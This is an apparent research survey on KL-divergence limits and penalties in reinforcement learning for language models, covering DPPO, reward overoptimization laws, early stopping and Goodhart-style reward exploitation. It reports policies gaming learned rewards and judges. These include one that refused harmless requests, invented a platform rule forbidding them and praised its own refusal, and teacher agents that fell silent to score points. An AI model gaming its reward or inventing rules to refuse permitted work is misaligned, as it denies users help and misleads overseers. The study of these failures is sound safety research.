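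The policy that the limit was measured from also mattered. Many training libraries have the trainer recompute the old policy's probabilities and measure change from those. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 60% and the trainer, with the same weights, gives it 20%. If change is measured from the recomputed 20%, the policy has not moved, and an update may lower the probability further. DPPO measures from the sampler's 60%, so the gap is already 0.4 and it blocks the update. When Qi and colleagues switched a stable DPPO run to the recomputed values and changed nothing else, it collapsed. Skipping the recomputation also cuts training computation by about 25%.

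Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent a collapse. It was enough to block updates on below-average responses when a token's probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more from the sampler's value. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. No more than 0.5% of updates crossed the 0.5 threshold, so a tiny share of the data caused the failure. They suggest that heavily punishing a token the model considers likely damages what it has learned. An average step KL could easily miss such a small group, which is a reason to limit each token separately instead of adjusting one β for the whole batch.

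In five larger experiments, most of them with 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts models, DPPO learned faster than GRPO with the raised clipping limit and stayed stable where the alternatives often failed. All methods measured change from the sampler, so the comparison isolates the choice between ratio and divergence. Some runs used "router replay", which makes the trainer reuse the sampler's choice of subnetworks. DPPO did better without it than the other methods did with it. The training library verl now documents DPPO, and Ivison and colleagues used it with a threshold of 0.1. In their runs it reduced collapse but did not eliminate it, and they also needed 32 responses per prompt to keep training steady.

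### IcePop, KPop and Kimi's interval

IcePop, which Ant Group developed and GLM-5 also uses, addresses sampler mismatch more directly. It divides the trainer's probability for a token by the generating program's and keeps the token's gradient only if the ratio is within an accepted range. If that range were 0.5 to 5, a token with a probability of 12% in the trainer and 2% in the generating program would be dropped, since its ratio is 6. Lambert groups IcePop with the method Moonshot AI uses for Kimi, which sets an interval on the logarithm of the ratio. An interval from −0.7 to 0.7, for example, accepts ratios between about 0.5 and 2.

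Both rules still use ratios, so the objection about rare tokens applies to them. A token with a probability of 0.01% in one program and 0.06% in the other also has a ratio of 6, and IcePop would discard it over a difference of 0.05 percentage points. Ant Group's successor method, KPop, is closer to DPPO. According to *From IcePop to KPop*, it replaces the fixed range with a limit on the two-outcome KL that adapts to each token's normal level of noise. This is also a form of adaptive KL control, but it adapts the limit for each token, and no controller steers the run toward a total KL.

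### What the new limits leave open

All these methods measure change from a recent sampler, and the sampler moves with the policy, so changes can add up over many rounds. Suppose a token that leads to undesirable behavior starts with a probability of 0.01%, and training keeps rewarding it. With a DPPO threshold of 0.1, its probability can rise by about 10 percentage points per round and reach 90% in nine rounds. With clipping at 1.28, reaching 90% would take 37 rounds. The terminal agents trained for 500 steps, which is long enough under either limit. At 90%, the KL divergence from the reference model at that one token is 8 nats.

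A small reference penalty would not have prevented this change if the change raised the reward by one point, because the penalty for 8 nats would be only 0.4 even at β = 0.05. Setting β to zero mainly removes protection for habits that the reward ignores, such as tone. Developers can still measure reference KL without penalizing it by regularly using a saved copy of the starting model to score a sample of responses, including some to prompts outside the training tasks.

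The gap matters more when the reward is learned. Qi and colleagues also trained two chat models against a reward model, and DPPO raised the reward model's scores faster and further than GRPO did. One of the chat models then won 80.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark judged by a language model, after adjustment for response length. That suggests real improvement in this case. But a method that raises a learned reward faster also sooner reaches outputs that the reward model scores unreliably, and a limit on step KL does not stop it there.

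## Does a divergence budget prevent reward overoptimization?

Limits on step KL don't stop a model from drifting away from its reference. A budget for reference KL can stop this drift before quality falls, but only if the developer knows where to set it. In the experiment that later work on this question builds on, stopping the run early worked just as well.

### A gold reward model in place of people

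Measuring overoptimization is laborious because people have to judge responses at many points during training, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people. They took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT and treated its scores as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and recorded the proxy and gold rewards.

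The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. Two formulas described the gold reward well. With d = √KL(π‖π_ref), and with R as the gain over the starting model,

best-of-n: R = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b·log d).

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. (The paper calls them α and β, but they are unrelated to the KL coefficient.) Roughly, a measures how much the policy gains at first, and b measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. In reinforcement learning, a was almost the same for every proxy, while b was smaller for larger proxies.

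Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near zero divergence, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

### Where the gold reward peaks

The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at

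d = a/(2b), where KL = a²/(4b²) and R = a²/(4b).

For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b·log d − b, so the peak is at

d = exp(a/b − 1), where KL = exp(2a/b − 2) and R = b·d.

The exponential makes the best budget for reinforcement learning very sensitive to the quality of the proxy. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold reward peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 1.8. If a better proxy lowers b to 0.3, the peak moves to 106 nats and the gain rises to 3.1. A budget that suits one reward model may therefore be several times too large or too small for another.

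The curves are fairly flat around the peak. If x is d divided by its value at the peak, the gain as a fraction of its maximum is x·(2 − x) under best-of-n and x·(1 − log x) under reinforcement learning, for any a and b.

| KL compared with KL at the peak | Share of best gain, best-of-n | Share of best gain, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
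| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

Setting the budget too low by some factor reduces the gain less than setting it too high by the same factor. Under reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at 7.4 times the best KL, and beyond that the policy is worse than the model it started from.

Policy size mattered less than proxy quality. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and so gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. A developer might therefore find a budget with a small policy and reuse it for a larger one with the same reward model, although Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes.

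The gold reward falls only if the noise in the proxy has heavier tails than a bell curve, or if the proxy's errors grow as the policy leaves the reward model's training data. Ordinary noise only slows the gold reward's rise. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance, half of any increase in the proxy is real, so the gold reward rises half as fast as the proxy. Gao and colleagues consider growing errors the more likely explanation. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a reward model might learn to reward length and keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

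### The penalty acted like early stopping

None of the runs described so far had a KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, a larger coefficient made the KL level off sooner, but the gold reward at any given KL stayed the same. A penalized run that settled at, say, 10 nats had no higher gold reward than an unpenalized run stopped at 10 nats.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL, as expected, because the tilted reference has the highest proxy reward possible for its divergence. Gold reward did not measurably increase, so the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward.

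Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They mostly used PPO's default settings and varied the penalty for only one policy size and one proxy size. They also noticed that PPO's limit on step KL seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit reference penalty, but they could not explain why.

A budget also doesn't carry over between methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n. A developer who finds the best KL for best-of-n, which takes little compute, can't use that number as the target for a PPO run. The two methods looked much more alike in plots of gold reward against proxy reward than in plots against KL. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the two rewards but reached a higher peak gold reward.

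### The same curve without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, and tried seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As β fell and KL grew, win rates rose and then declined. In the runs with the loosest KL limits, the models performed best after only a quarter of the training data.

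The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. The best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in √KL, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The experiments therefore support the claim that win rates rise and then fall as √KL grows, but they don't show which of the two formulas describes that pattern.

Overoptimization is possible here because preference pairs contain no information about responses outside the dataset. Suppose the data contain two responses, each preferred to the other once, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities under the policy, so a policy that gives each 50% and a policy that gives each 5% have the same loss. The second policy can put the other 90% on a response that nobody has judged.

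Model size and the choice of loss both affected how much a model overoptimized at a given β. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Rafailov and colleagues also found that models with small KL budgets relied more heavily on response length, and they suggest that a tightly constrained policy learns the simplest features of the data first.

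### Penalties against a weak judge

Many developers now use a language model as a judge in place of a conventional reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with such judges. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b gave the gold scores, from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to imitate them. Some of these judges scored responses without reasoning first. Policies trained against them eventually earned near-perfect scores from their own judge while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

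The researchers then tried KL coefficients (β) of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, which had 14 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The policy exploited the judge at every setting. This is strong evidence against relying on a typical coefficient, but weaker evidence against a budget. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so by the Gaussian formula the best policy is 1/(2β²) nats from the reference, which is 50 nats even at β = 0.1. The sweep may never have held the policy close to its starting point. A controller with a target of 5 or 10 nats would have tested a budget directly.

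A gold score that keeps rising during training doesn't rule out overoptimization, because the policy may have learned to exploit the gold judge too. Gold scores kept rising for policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring. But when Liu and colleagues read the responses of one such policy, they found that it refused harmless requests, invented a platform rule that forbade them, and added a note praising the refusal. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave these responses high scores, and on a separate creative writing benchmark GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's output to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. These runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether a divergence budget would have prevented the exploit.

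### Where a penalty helped

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) contains the best recent evidence in favor of a KL penalty, although it proposes replacing that penalty. The researchers argue that exploits tend to be sharp peaks, where a slight change in the response makes the proxy reward jump. Their method penalizes the squared length of the reward's gradient, which steers training toward weights where small changes barely affect the reward. They compared it with a KL penalty and with no penalty, using Qwen 2.5 models on three kinds of reward. The figures for AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, are win rates against reference responses, and those for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are true accuracy.

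| Task and reward | Policy size | Starting model | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, learned reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, learned reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, learned reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| GSM8K, weak judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
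| GSM8K, weak judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K, rule-based check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| GSM8K, rule-based check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The largest difference is on GSM8K with a weak judge, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was given the correct answer but still scored wrong ones highly. Without a penalty, the larger policy ended at 1.9% accuracy, far below where it started. With a KL penalty, it reached 55.5%. But these scores are from the end of training, and the researchers show that the smaller policy's accuracy peaked early and then collapsed. Stopping training at the peak might have prevented much of the loss that the penalty prevented.

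The AlpacaFarm results are harder to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' findings. Ackermann and colleagues stopped those runs early both with and without a KL penalty, and the penalty still added 4 to 9 percentage points, so in this setting it had a benefit that early stopping did not provide. The advantage is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because the researchers searched for the best penalty strength, which gave the penalized method more attempts.

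When the reward came from a rule-based check, the KL penalty lowered the smaller policy's score by 8 points and barely changed the larger one's. This is consistent with recipes for training reasoning models in which the penalty was dropped once there was no learned reward to overoptimize.

The same paper also tested periodic resets of the reference model on summarization, with a separate 8-billion-parameter gold model. For a policy with 1 billion parameters, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. At the same KL from the original model, the policy trained with resets had a higher gold reward than policies trained with any fixed β, even though resetting the reference is in theory equivalent to lowering β. This contradicts the idea that gold reward depends only on KL. How a policy reaches a given KL can matter as much as the KL itself, which is all that a budget controls.

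### Where a penalty did harm

With a verifiable reward, a penalty can preserve the starting model's mistakes. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied this in a model small enough for them to calculate every probability exactly. It had about 100,000 parameters and answered 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the check accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer.

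Under the tilted-reference formula, two responses with the same reward keep their probability ratio from the reference model at every β. Suppose the reference model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the accepted wrong answer 5% of the time. The best penalized policy then gives eight right answers for every accepted wrong one, so it can't be right more than 89% of the time. Before training, 12.8% of the accepted answers in the experiment were wrong, and the formula predicts that this share won't change.

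Training without a penalty did better than the formula predicted when each problem had its own accepted wrong answer. Because all the problems share the same weights, rejecting that answer on the other 63 problems lowered its probability on every problem. The share of accepted answers that were wrong fell to about 2%, and accuracy reached 97.8%. A KL penalty with β = 0.3 returned that share to its original level and cut accuracy to 82.1%.

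Part of the lost accuracy probably has a simpler cause, which is that β is too large. At β = 0.3, the formula multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by only 28. If the reference model gives accepted answers to a hard problem 10% of the time, the best policy gives them 76% of the time. A smaller β would avoid that loss but would still preserve the ratio of right to wrong answers among those accepted.

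The effect reversed when the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64 problems. In runs with GRPO, the share of accepted answers that were wrong then rose by 66 percentage points, and a pull back toward the starting model would have been useful. Li and colleagues conclude that a penalty helps only if the starting model has a better mix of right and wrong answers than training would produce. The researchers planted the wrong answers, and a large model's mistakes rarely take the form of one identical string, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over.

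### How much divergence the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a proxy safer to optimize, but they found no clean law for it. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a law. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, the gain in gold reward grows roughly as

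√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the two limits the gain, so the budget K should grow in proportion to log M. A smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a larger one goes beyond what the data can support.

The proof assumes that the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The limit from the budget uses the standard inequality that, for any quantity f, the average of f under the trained policy is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of exp(f) under the reference model.

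1. Let f = t·(R − μ), where R is the gold reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number.
2. The reference model knows nothing about the rewards, so the logarithm on the right is at most t²σ²/2.
3. Dividing by t shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2.
4. This is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K).

The data limits the gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. At best, the policy picks the best of the responses in the data. The highest of N draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ is about σ·√(2·log N) above the mean. If only a fraction p of all responses suits a given prompt, N is about 2pM, and the exact bound on the gain is σ·√(2·log(1 + 2pM)).

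A policy can come close to both limits. People can completely rank √(2M) responses by comparing every pair, which takes at most M comparisons. Choosing the best of about exp(K) of these responses then stays within the divergence budget. For large M, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit, and the same law holds when the labels are noisy.

The budget grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. With p = 1, the most favorable case, 600 comparisons support 7.1 nats and 300,000 support 13.3, so each doubling of the data adds 0.7 nats. This 500-fold increase in data raises the limit on the gain by only 37%. The true value of p is unknown, so the law shows how a budget should grow with the data but not what its starting value should be.

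To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, then used each one to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M did practically as well, at 99.0%, because it only doubles over this range, so √log M is almost a linear function of it. For the two larger proxies, √log M fit better than log M when the labels had no noise.

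The advice about budgets rests mainly on the theory, because these fits describe how high the gold reward peaks, not how much KL it takes to reach the peak. The theory also explains only why gains level off. Its proof uses the best proxy that the data allow, whose predictions are right on average, so a larger budget stops helping but never does harm. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured comes from proxies that fall short of this ideal. The experiments also used best-of-n and reweighted samples from the reference model, not policy training. PPO uses more KL for the same gain, so 13 nats would not be a sensible target for a PPO run with 300,000 comparisons.

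### What early stopping would buy equally well

A divergence budget limits the damage from a wrong proxy reward even if nobody notices the error. This is useful because the proxy reward keeps rising during overoptimization, so developers can't detect the problem by watching it. However, if gold reward depends only on KL, a developer can get the same protection by measuring KL and ending the run at the chosen value, without adding a penalty to the objective or searching for β.

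Early stopping can also use better signals than KL. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stopped training when a separate detector found signs of reward exploitation. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this gave higher win rates on two datasets than training with a KL penalty. The most direct signal is a small, regular sample of gold labels, from people or from a much stronger judge. A developer needs some of these labels anyway to choose a budget, because neither the proxy reward nor the KL shows where the gold reward peaks.

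Gold labels can also be used to improve the proxy, which moves the peak in gold reward to a higher KL. Gao and colleagues extended their formula to training in k rounds, with a new reward model for each round. If the constants stay the same and the distances (square roots of KL) add across rounds, the best gain is k times as large and comes at k² times the KL. Two rounds, for example, would double the best gain and reach it at four times the KL.

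The choice of responses to label for correcting the judge also matters. Suppose a judge overrates a kind of response that the starting model gives once in 1,000 times, scoring it 1 point above good responses. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives that response 96% of the time, with a KL divergence of only 6.4 nats from the starting model. But a sample of 100 ordinary responses from the starting model has a 90% chance of missing the error entirely. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, instead label responses from a distribution based on the model optimized against the judge, with extra weight on that model's rarer outputs. In their tests on clinical notes and on flattery, correcting the judge with these labels reduced exploitation, while correcting it with labels on ordinary responses did not.

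A KL penalty is still worth trying with a learned reward, since it improved the AlpacaFarm runs even with early stopping. With an adaptive controller, it is easier to forget to decide when to stop, because a steady KL can make a run look safe. But after the policy reaches the target KL, training continues to optimize the proxy reward at that KL. In Gao and colleagues' penalized runs, extra proxy reward of this kind did not increase the gold reward.

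## Can a divergence budget guarantee safe behavior in principle?

A divergence budget limits how often a policy can show any given behavior, but the limit is loose at the budgets developers commonly use. The limit also depends on what the reference model does and on what the divergence measures.

### How far a rare behavior can grow

Suppose the reference model shows some harmful behavior in a fraction p of its responses, and the trained policy shows it in a fraction q. Sort all responses into two groups, those with the behavior and those without. Grouping responses never increases KL divergence, so a policy within K nats of the reference must satisfy

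q · log(q/p) + (1−q) · log((1−q)/(1−p)) ≤ K.

The largest q that satisfies this is the worst case. A policy reaches it by multiplying the probabilities of all responses in the first group by one factor and those in the second group by another.

| Rate under the reference model | Highest rate at 0.15 nats | At 1 nat | At 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.1% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.7% | 9.5% | 76% |
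| 1 in 1 billion | 1.0% | 5.9% | 52% |

The worst case depends on the logarithm of p, so making a behavior 1,000 times rarer in the reference model helps little. If the behavior has a one-in-a-million chance in the reference model, keeping it to at most one in 1,000 after fine-tuning would require a budget of about 0.006 nats per response, whereas choosing the better of two samples uses 0.19 nats.

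These budgets are per response. At 0.15 nats per token, the total divergence passes 13.8 nats after about 92 tokens, which is enough to make a one-in-a-million behavior certain. Risk also grows with the number of responses, since an agent that shows a behavior in 1.7% of its responses has an 82% chance of showing it at least once in 100 independent responses.

Whether a policy gets near the worst case depends on the reward. Under the tilted-reference formula with β = 0.1, a behavior with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference rises to a probability of about 77% if it scores 1.5 points above everything else. The resulting policy diverges from the reference by about 10 nats.

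### What an average over prompts allows

Aouad and colleagues define the budget as an average over prompts. Training doesn't change how often each prompt occurs, so the table still applies to the overall rate of a behavior, but not to its rate on a particular kind of prompt. With an average budget of 0.15 nats, a policy could match the reference model on 98.9% of prompts and, on the other 1.1%, always show a behavior that the reference model shows one time in a million.

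Changing the behavior only on rarer prompts adds almost nothing to the average divergence. If one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with a dangerous task, making the behavior certain on those prompts adds only 0.0014 nats to the average. A separate limit for every prompt would prevent this in theory, but developers can measure divergence only on the prompts they try.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

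The next objection concerns heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of a reward exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential in t. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the reference model's rewards have such a tail, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward at a reference KL arbitrarily close to zero.

For example, suppose the reference model's rewards are at least 1 and exceed t with probability 1/t³, for an average of 1.5. A new policy copies the reference model but draws 1% of its responses from those that score above 1,000. These responses average 1,500, so they raise the average reward by about 15 points, and the policy's divergence from the reference model is 0.15 nats. If the policy instead draws 0.001% of its responses from those above 1 million, the gain is still about 15 points, but the divergence falls to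 0.0003 nats. If the share falls slightly more slowly than the threshold rises, the gain grows without limit while the divergence still shrinks toward zero.

Suppose the proxy reward is true quality plus an error. If quality has a light tail and the error has a heavy one, a policy with a small divergence from the reference model can gain unlimited proxy reward while its average quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" here means that optimization achieves no real improvement. The second policy in the example behaves like the reference model in 99.999% of its responses, and whether it does harm depends on the other 0.001%.

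The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the example, the reference model scores above 1 million once in 10¹⁸ responses, so a policy that learns from its own samples would have to reach such responses through a series of increasingly high-scoring ones. Kwa and colleagues agree that the outcome depends on how training proceeds, but they think a cap on KL, or a controller with a KL target, will probably produce almost no real gain, because once exploits score very highly, a policy at its KL limit gets more reward by making them more extreme and giving up quality elsewhere. They support this with a toy model rather than a proof.

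### When the penalty does help

If the proxy's error and the true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, lowering β raises the best policy's true quality without limit. In that case, the proxy's error only slows this improvement, as with the bell-curve noise in the previous section.

Independence between a proxy's error and true quality is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality and noisy only for ordinary responses, those within one standard deviation of the mean. The highest scores then come almost entirely from ordinary responses that the proxy overrates by chance. Average quality can't rise more than one standard deviation above the mean, however strongly one selects for the proxy.

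The researchers also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. Its scores on random tokens were harder to classify. A search for high-scoring inputs found one that scored about 1.9 points above average, but the Llama model would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.02 points, with a KL divergence of 13 nats.

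This evidence suggests that heavy tails are not the usual problem today, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured comes from errors that depend on quality.

### Staying close to an imitator

Even a tight divergence budget only keeps a policy close to its reference model. In language model training, that model usually imitates human writing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can stay close to such a model and still act unlike the people it imitates.

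A policy can stay close to an imitator and still be far from the person it imitates, partly because KL divergence has no triangle inequality. Suppose the person never takes some action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time. Imitation training minimizes KL(person‖imitator), which is only 0.01 nats here. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but KL(policy‖person) is infinite because the policy sometimes takes an action the person never takes.

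Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter programs more weight.

1. Take any program that predicts the person's behavior well. A variant of it makes identical predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then switches to maximizing the reward.
2. Because the event has never happened, the data can't distinguish the two programs.
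3. If describing the event and the switch takes n extra bits, the variant keeps at least 2⁻ⁿ times the original program's weight.
4. An agent can wait for the event and then follow the variant. This costs at most n·log 2 nats in total, however long the agent continues.

If the switch takes 100 bits, it adds at most 69 nats of KL divergence, or 0.00007 nats per token over a million-token run. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this raises the divergence extremely slowly. The argument assumes an agent that can find the reward-maximizing strategy and an imitator that no computer can run exactly, so its relevance to real models needs testing.

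They tested part of it with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's lines and served as the reference model. The reward was how positive the student sounded, from 0 to 1. They first tried a fixed coefficient, but it was either too weak to restrain a successful strategy or too strong for the agent to learn anything. They then built a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode into the policy.

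The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5. Starting the silence used a lot of the divergence budget, but after a few empty turns Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was about as frequent with a 10-nat budget and more frequent with a 20-nat budget, even though the divergence per token was lower. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the original model's teaching above the 10-nat agents' in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agents' in 89%.

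Making a one-in-22,000 pattern certain takes roughly ten nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agents were probably further from human behavior than from Mixtral. The agents clearly behaved badly within a fairly small budget, though not dangerously. The researchers also discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because it had earned too little reward.

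The proposed remedy is a more cautious reference model. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. The leftover probability goes to asking a person for help. If the true explanation is in the set, this model never gives an action more probability than the person would, so any policy within K nats of it is also within K nats of the person. Such a policy cannot take an action the person would never take. No one yet knows a practical way to build such a model, and the agent would sometimes have to stop and wait for help.

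### Limiting the states a policy visits

Small changes in an agent's actions can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of leaving a safe state at each step and can't return. Raising that chance to 2% produces a KL divergence of only 0.004 nats per step, but the probability of still being safe after 100 steps falls from 37% to 13%.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore limit how much training changes the occupancy measure, which is the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action. They also replace KL with chi-squared divergence, the average of π/π_ref − 1 over the policy's own samples, with π and π_ref now standing for the two occupancy measures. Let c be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the starting policy. If gains are in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, then

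true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1−c²) · χ²) ) / c.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain above 0.6 guarantees a real improvement. The largest possible proxy gain at that divergence is 1, which guarantees a true gain of 0.5. The bound is useful only if training can make its right-hand side positive, which is not always possible. Estimating the correlation also requires some measurements of the true reward.

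Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad class based on actions, which includes penalties on KL and chi-squared divergence, can give such a guarantee. Their proof uses an example like the one above, with divergence averaged over time, and much of the weakness comes from that averaging. In the example, the KL adds up to about 0.2 nats over the episode, and a limit on the total restricts how far the distribution of outcomes can move.

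The experiments tested the methods on simulated traffic, pandemic policy and insulin control, a small grid world, and a chatbot. The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, where higher is better.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
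| Insulin control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Any penalty prevented most of the damage. On insulin control and pandemic policy, the action penalty mostly just preserved the starting policy, while the occupancy penalty allowed real progress. These results use the coefficient that gave the best true reward, which a developer could not normally identify. The method also relies on a second network to estimate the divergence, so the formal guarantee holds only as far as that estimate is accurate.

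For a chatbot, the state is the text so far, and limiting actions is equivalent to limiting states. The chatbot experiment therefore compared only the two divergences, KL and chi-squared, which had close scores of 16.81 and 16.94. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction between actions and states to matter for language models that use tools or hold longer conversations. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same idea with a max-min objective, which trains the policy for the worst-case reward instead of a single assumed one.

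### Divergences that penalize large ratios

A KL budget limits rare behaviors only weakly because KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, and the logarithm grows slowly as the ratio increases. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, so it limits them more strongly. An inequality in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) implies that if a behavior occurs at rate p under the reference model, its new rate is at most √(p·(1 + χ²)).

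To compare budgets that use different units, the table below sets each one just high enough to permit best-of-60,000 sampling, which is about 10 nats from the reference model. It shows how common a one-in-a-million behavior could become under each budget.

| Limited quantity | Budget | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.9998 | About 100% |
| KL divergence | 10 nats | 76% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 30,000 | 17% |
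| Largest probability ratio | 60,000 | 6% |

Total variation does worst because moving a given amount of probability uses the same share of the budget whichever response receives it, even one that the reference model would never give. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

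Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, respond to the heavy-tail argument with Rényi divergence, a family of divergences with an adjustable order, α. Rényi divergence approaches KL as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio as α grows. For a class of heavy-tailed rewards, they prove that a fixed budget with α above 1 keeps the reward gain finite. However, the bound does not shrink to zero with the budget, and it limits the gain in proxy reward without showing that the true reward improves.

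Zhang and colleagues agree that ordinary reward models look light-tailed, so they created heavy tails by raising the proxy reward to a power while keeping its sign. At the eighth power, a score of 2 becomes 256. With a KL penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's gold reward rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and leveled off. The pattern was similar when the policy attacked a reward model with strings of meaningless tokens, a more realistic exploit. But they used the same coefficient for every order, and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises. The higher orders may have helped partly because they made the penalty stronger, and a KL penalty with a larger coefficient would have tested this.

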